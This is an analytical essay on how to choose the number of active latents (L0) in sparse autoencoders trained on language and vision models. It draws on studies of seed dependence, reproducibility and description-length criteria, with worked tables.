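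The peak was wide at L0s of 10 and 2,000, which suggests mixed latents. It was much narrower at 200 and narrower still at 750, but at 750 there was also a large hump of projections above about 10. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents were cleaner at 750 than at 200, while others were more mixed. If so, an L0 of 750 was too low for some latents and too high for others.

The histogram pools all latents and tokens, so it cannot show which latents make up the hump. Many latents might each project strongly on a few tokens, or a few latents might project strongly on nearly every token, like the dense latents that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 small at high k. Tracking individual latents as L0 changes would be more direct.

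Even if their reading is right, a true average L0 can still exist. Suppose one feature is present on 30% of tokens and another on 10%, so together they contribute 0.40 to the true L0. An SAE whose latents for these features fire on 25% and 15% of tokens also has an L0 of 0.40, but the first latent fires too rarely and the second too often. A single threshold for all latents, as in BatchTopK, can produce this error, which JumpReLU's separate thresholds can in principle avoid. The finding is therefore an objection to shared thresholds and to relying on L0 alone to check an SAE.

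The number of active latents can also differ between tokens, and Lamsiyah and colleagues describe rules that let this number vary more than BatchTopK and JumpReLU do. Top-AFA calculates it for each activation by assuming that dictionary directions are nearly at right angles, and AdaptiveK uses a learned estimate of how complex the input is. A third method, Group Bias Adaptation, aims for latents that cover a chosen range of firing frequencies. In the synthetic test with 128 features, it recovered all of them when the chosen range covered the true frequencies, and 3.9% when it did not. Using this method therefore means choosing several unknown frequencies instead of one unknown L0.

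These rules are all consistent with the sum above because it is an average over tokens. But the sum depends on the text. A layer that averages 200 active features per token on web pages might average more or fewer on source code, so an SAE trained on one could have the wrong L0 for the other.

### Does the right L0 depend on the width?

If an SAE learns the n most common features, its best L0 is the sum of their frequencies, which grows with n, as it did in the toy model. The growth could be slow. Word frequencies are roughly proportional to 1/i, where i is the word's rank. If feature frequencies follow the same pattern, capped at 1, and the best L0 is 200 for an SAE with 32,768 latents, then each doubling of the width adds about 17, and the best L0 for a million latents is about 285. If rare features are rarer than this, the increase is smaller. With growth this slow, it would make sense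 to speak of a correct L0 for each width, and a value found at one width would be a fair guess for similar widths.

But this assumes that each new latent represents a new feature. Wider SAEs also split features and learn combinations of them, and L0 then depends on how one chooses to describe the activation. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) gives an example with two features, A and B. An SAE can have one latent for each, or three latents for "A without B", "B without A" and "both". Either SAE reconstructs every input exactly. If each feature is present on 20% of tokens and both on 4%, the L0 is 0.40 with two latents and 0.36 with three.

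Absorption raises the same problem for hierarchical features. An SAE can have latents for "animal" and "bird", which are both active on a bird token, or for "any other animal" and "bird", where only "bird" is active. The activations alone don't determine which count is correct.

The best reply is that how the language model uses its activations may settle the question, even if the activations alone do not. If later layers use the same "animal" direction whether or not the animal is a bird, the first description is the better account of the model. Researchers would have to test this by changing the activations and observing the effects, which is difficult. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which editing a direction changed a model's answer through a pathway that the model did not use before the edit. Such an edit can change the answer without showing that the direction was one of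 the model's own features.

Curved features make it even harder to count active features, because a point on a circle needs one or two active latents, depending on how many latents tile the circle. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso leave curved features out of their study, so it does not define a true L0 for a model that has them.

### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

If a correct L0 is valuable because it yields the model's own features, two SAEs trained at that L0 should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. They paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings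 gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two with 131,072 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of each SAE's latents appeared in none of the others.

Many of these unshared latents are interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted its firing with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its closest match in the other SAE fired on single characters inside longer words. On average, though, latents shared by more SAEs were easier to describe.

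Overlap fell as SAEs got wider and as k increased, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller L1-trained SAEs found overlaps above 90%. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, not a universal list of the features a model uses. On this view, asking for the correct L0 makes little sense because there is no unique set of features to count.

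*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is a partial reply. It estimates, for each latent, how likely a similar one is to reappear in an independent run. The latents that reappear carry most of what matters for reconstruction and the model's predictions. The others have little effect individually and respond mostly to rare surface patterns in the text. In a synthetic model, different runs found the same low-dimensional subspaces but divided them into different latents.

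A three-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Six latents, pointing in both directions along three perpendicular axes, can reconstruct any point in the space. So can six latents along a second set of axes with the directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. No latent in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any latent in the other, so by the 0.7 rule the two SAEs share no latents. Yet both SAEs need exactly three active latents to reconstruct nearly every point.

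The number of active latents can therefore be definite even when the latents vary with the random seed. This is the best defence of a correct L0 against seed dependence, but it makes the idea less attractive, because an SAE with the right L0 would use the right number of directions while the directions themselves would still depend partly on the seed.

### How agreement changes with width and L0

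In a more systematic study from October 2026, Choi and colleagues trained three SAEs with different seeds at each combination of three widths and three L0 values, and measured the average similarity between matched decoder directions. The table shows the results for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and on CLIP, a vision model, both of which have 768-dimensional activations.

| Latents | Pythia, L0 = 32 | Pythia, L0 = 64 | Pythia, L0 = 128 | CLIP, L0 = 32 | CLIP, L0 = 64 | CLIP, L0 = 128 |
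|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 12,288 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Agreement falls as width or L0 increases on Pythia, as Paulo and Belrose had found, and also on GPT-2 small. If agreement measured how close an SAE is to the correct L0, the best L0 for these models would be 32 or lower, far below the roughly 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate for Gemma 2 2B. The models differ in size, so the two results need not conflict.

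For CLIP, by contrast, agreement is highest at an L0 of 32 in the narrowest SAEs and at 64 in the widest. This shift would occur if the best L0 rose with width, but it is weak evidence at most, since the grid has only three values of L0 and the difference at the middle width is only 0.01.

In Choi and colleagues' synthetic tests, decoder agreement between SAEs had a 0.90 correlation with recovery of the true features across methods and data sets. But SAEs can also agree on wrong features. With 12,288 features of very uneven frequency, Matching Pursuit SAEs reached a similarity of 0.60 with one another and only 0.19 with the true features.

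Too low an L0 could cause the same kind of error. Below the true L0, SAEs mix features according to the correlations between them. These correlations are the same for every seed, so SAEs trained with different seeds may mix features in the same way. Above the true L0, many different sets of latents reconstruct equally well, and which one an SAE learns can depend on the seed. Agreement between seeds would then be high when L0 is too low and fall when it is too high, so using it to choose L0 would bias the choice towards low values. The synthetic tests don't cover this case because their TopK SAEs always had k equal to the average number of active features.

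Part of the drop in agreement at larger widths may also come from stopping training too early. Every language-model SAE in the grid was trained on 500 million tokens, although wider SAEs need more to converge and longer training increases agreement.

Some of the disagreement also comes from the SAE's design. On Pythia with 3,072 latents, ConSDL's agreement fell from 0.88 at an L0 near 32 to 0.85 near 128, a much smaller drop than TopK's. SAEs with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty did about as well, at 0.90 and 0.84, but contained more duplicate latents. Choosing active latents better therefore makes the result depend less on L0. Choi and colleagues tested only small models, and their method takes more compute to train because it solves a separate problem for each activation.

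### The shortest description as a criterion

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a way to choose n and k that does not require a list of true features. They treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each token, the sender transmits which latents are active and how strongly, and the receiver rebuilds the activation. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, the best one has the shortest messages. If each strength takes B bits, the length per token is at most about

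$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 n).$$

The first term counts the bits needed to send the strengths, and the second counts the bits needed to identify the active latents. An SAE for GPT-2 small with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw numbers at the same precision would take 5,376.

At the opposite extreme, an SAE could have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens and activate only one at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but they seem to have multiplied two terms that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, still more than the ordinary SAE needs. The comparison slightly favours the ordinary SAE, because it loses some information and the extremes lose none.

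They tested the criterion on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by training SAEs of different widths to the same error. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, and very wide ones with a low L0 learned nearly whole digits. The SAE with the shortest description lay in between, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is attractive because the criterion selected an SAE with reusable parts without using any labels. They did not run this test on a language model.

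OpenAI's scaling law for GPT-4 allows a rough version of the test. The table lists SAEs that the law predicts to have the same error, 0.34. The third column gives the bits needed to identify the active latents when their order doesn't matter, which is slightly fewer than in the formula above. The fourth adds 7 bits for each active latent's strength. The last also adds the bits needed to send the decoder, divided across 100 million tokens, assuming 768 dimensions and 8 bits per number.

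| k | Latents | Bits to name the latents | With strengths | With a share of the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 131,072 | 1,460 | 2,356 | 2,364 |
| 64 | 440,000 | 904 | 1,352 | 1,379 |
| 32 | 2.4 million | 561 | 785 | 932 |
| 16 | 31 million | 354 | 466 | 2,371 |

An SAE with 131,072 latents and k = 32 would need only about 426 bits to specify which latents are active, but its predicted error is 0.42, so it does not belong in this comparison.

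The description keeps getting shorter as the SAE gets wider and sparser if we leave out the decoder, but k = 32 is best if we include it. If the decoder's bits were spread over a billion tokens, k = 16 would be best, at 656 bits against 800. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the decoder because it adds a negligible number of bits per token when there is enough data. The figures for k = 16 extend the law beyond the values of k that OpenAI fitted, but they suggest that the best pair of width and k depends on how much text one wants to describe, which is not a property of the language model.

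### Shorter descriptions and true features

Description length does correct one bias of sparsity. In the example with features A and B, the three-latent version always has the lower L0 but not always the shorter description. The table assumes that each feature is present on 20% of tokens and counts only the bits needed to specify which latents are active.

| Tokens with both features | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
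|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent) | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1.44 | 1.51 |
| 16% (strongly correlated) | 0.40 | 0.24 | 1.44 | 1.12 |

If features A and B are independent, the criterion keeps one latent for each, whereas a sparsity penalty would add a latent for the pair. The criterion also favors a latent for the pair when A and B are strongly correlated, even though the activations still consist of A and B.

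The criterion can also favour absorption. Suppose 20% of tokens concern animals and a quarter of those concern birds. Latents for "animal" and "bird" take 1.01 bits per token if they are encoded separately, while latents for "bird" and "any other animal" take 0.90. Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid this with a code that specifies whether "bird" is active only when "animal" is, which takes 0.88 bits. Ordinary SAEs have no such hierarchy built in, so applying the criterion to them would favour the latents that researchers regard as faulty.

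In the 50-feature toy model, whether the shortest description gives the correct L0 depends on how much reconstruction error is acceptable. If the reconstruction must be almost perfect, an SAE with 50 latents needs an L0 of about 11, and both criteria lead to the true features. If an error of 2.73 is acceptable, the mixed SAE with L0 = 5 reaches it with about 56 bits per input, counting 7 bits per strength. The correct latents would need an L0 of about 8 and 85 bits, so the shortest description uses the mixed latents. SAEs trained on language models are usually in the second situation, because their reconstruction error is large.
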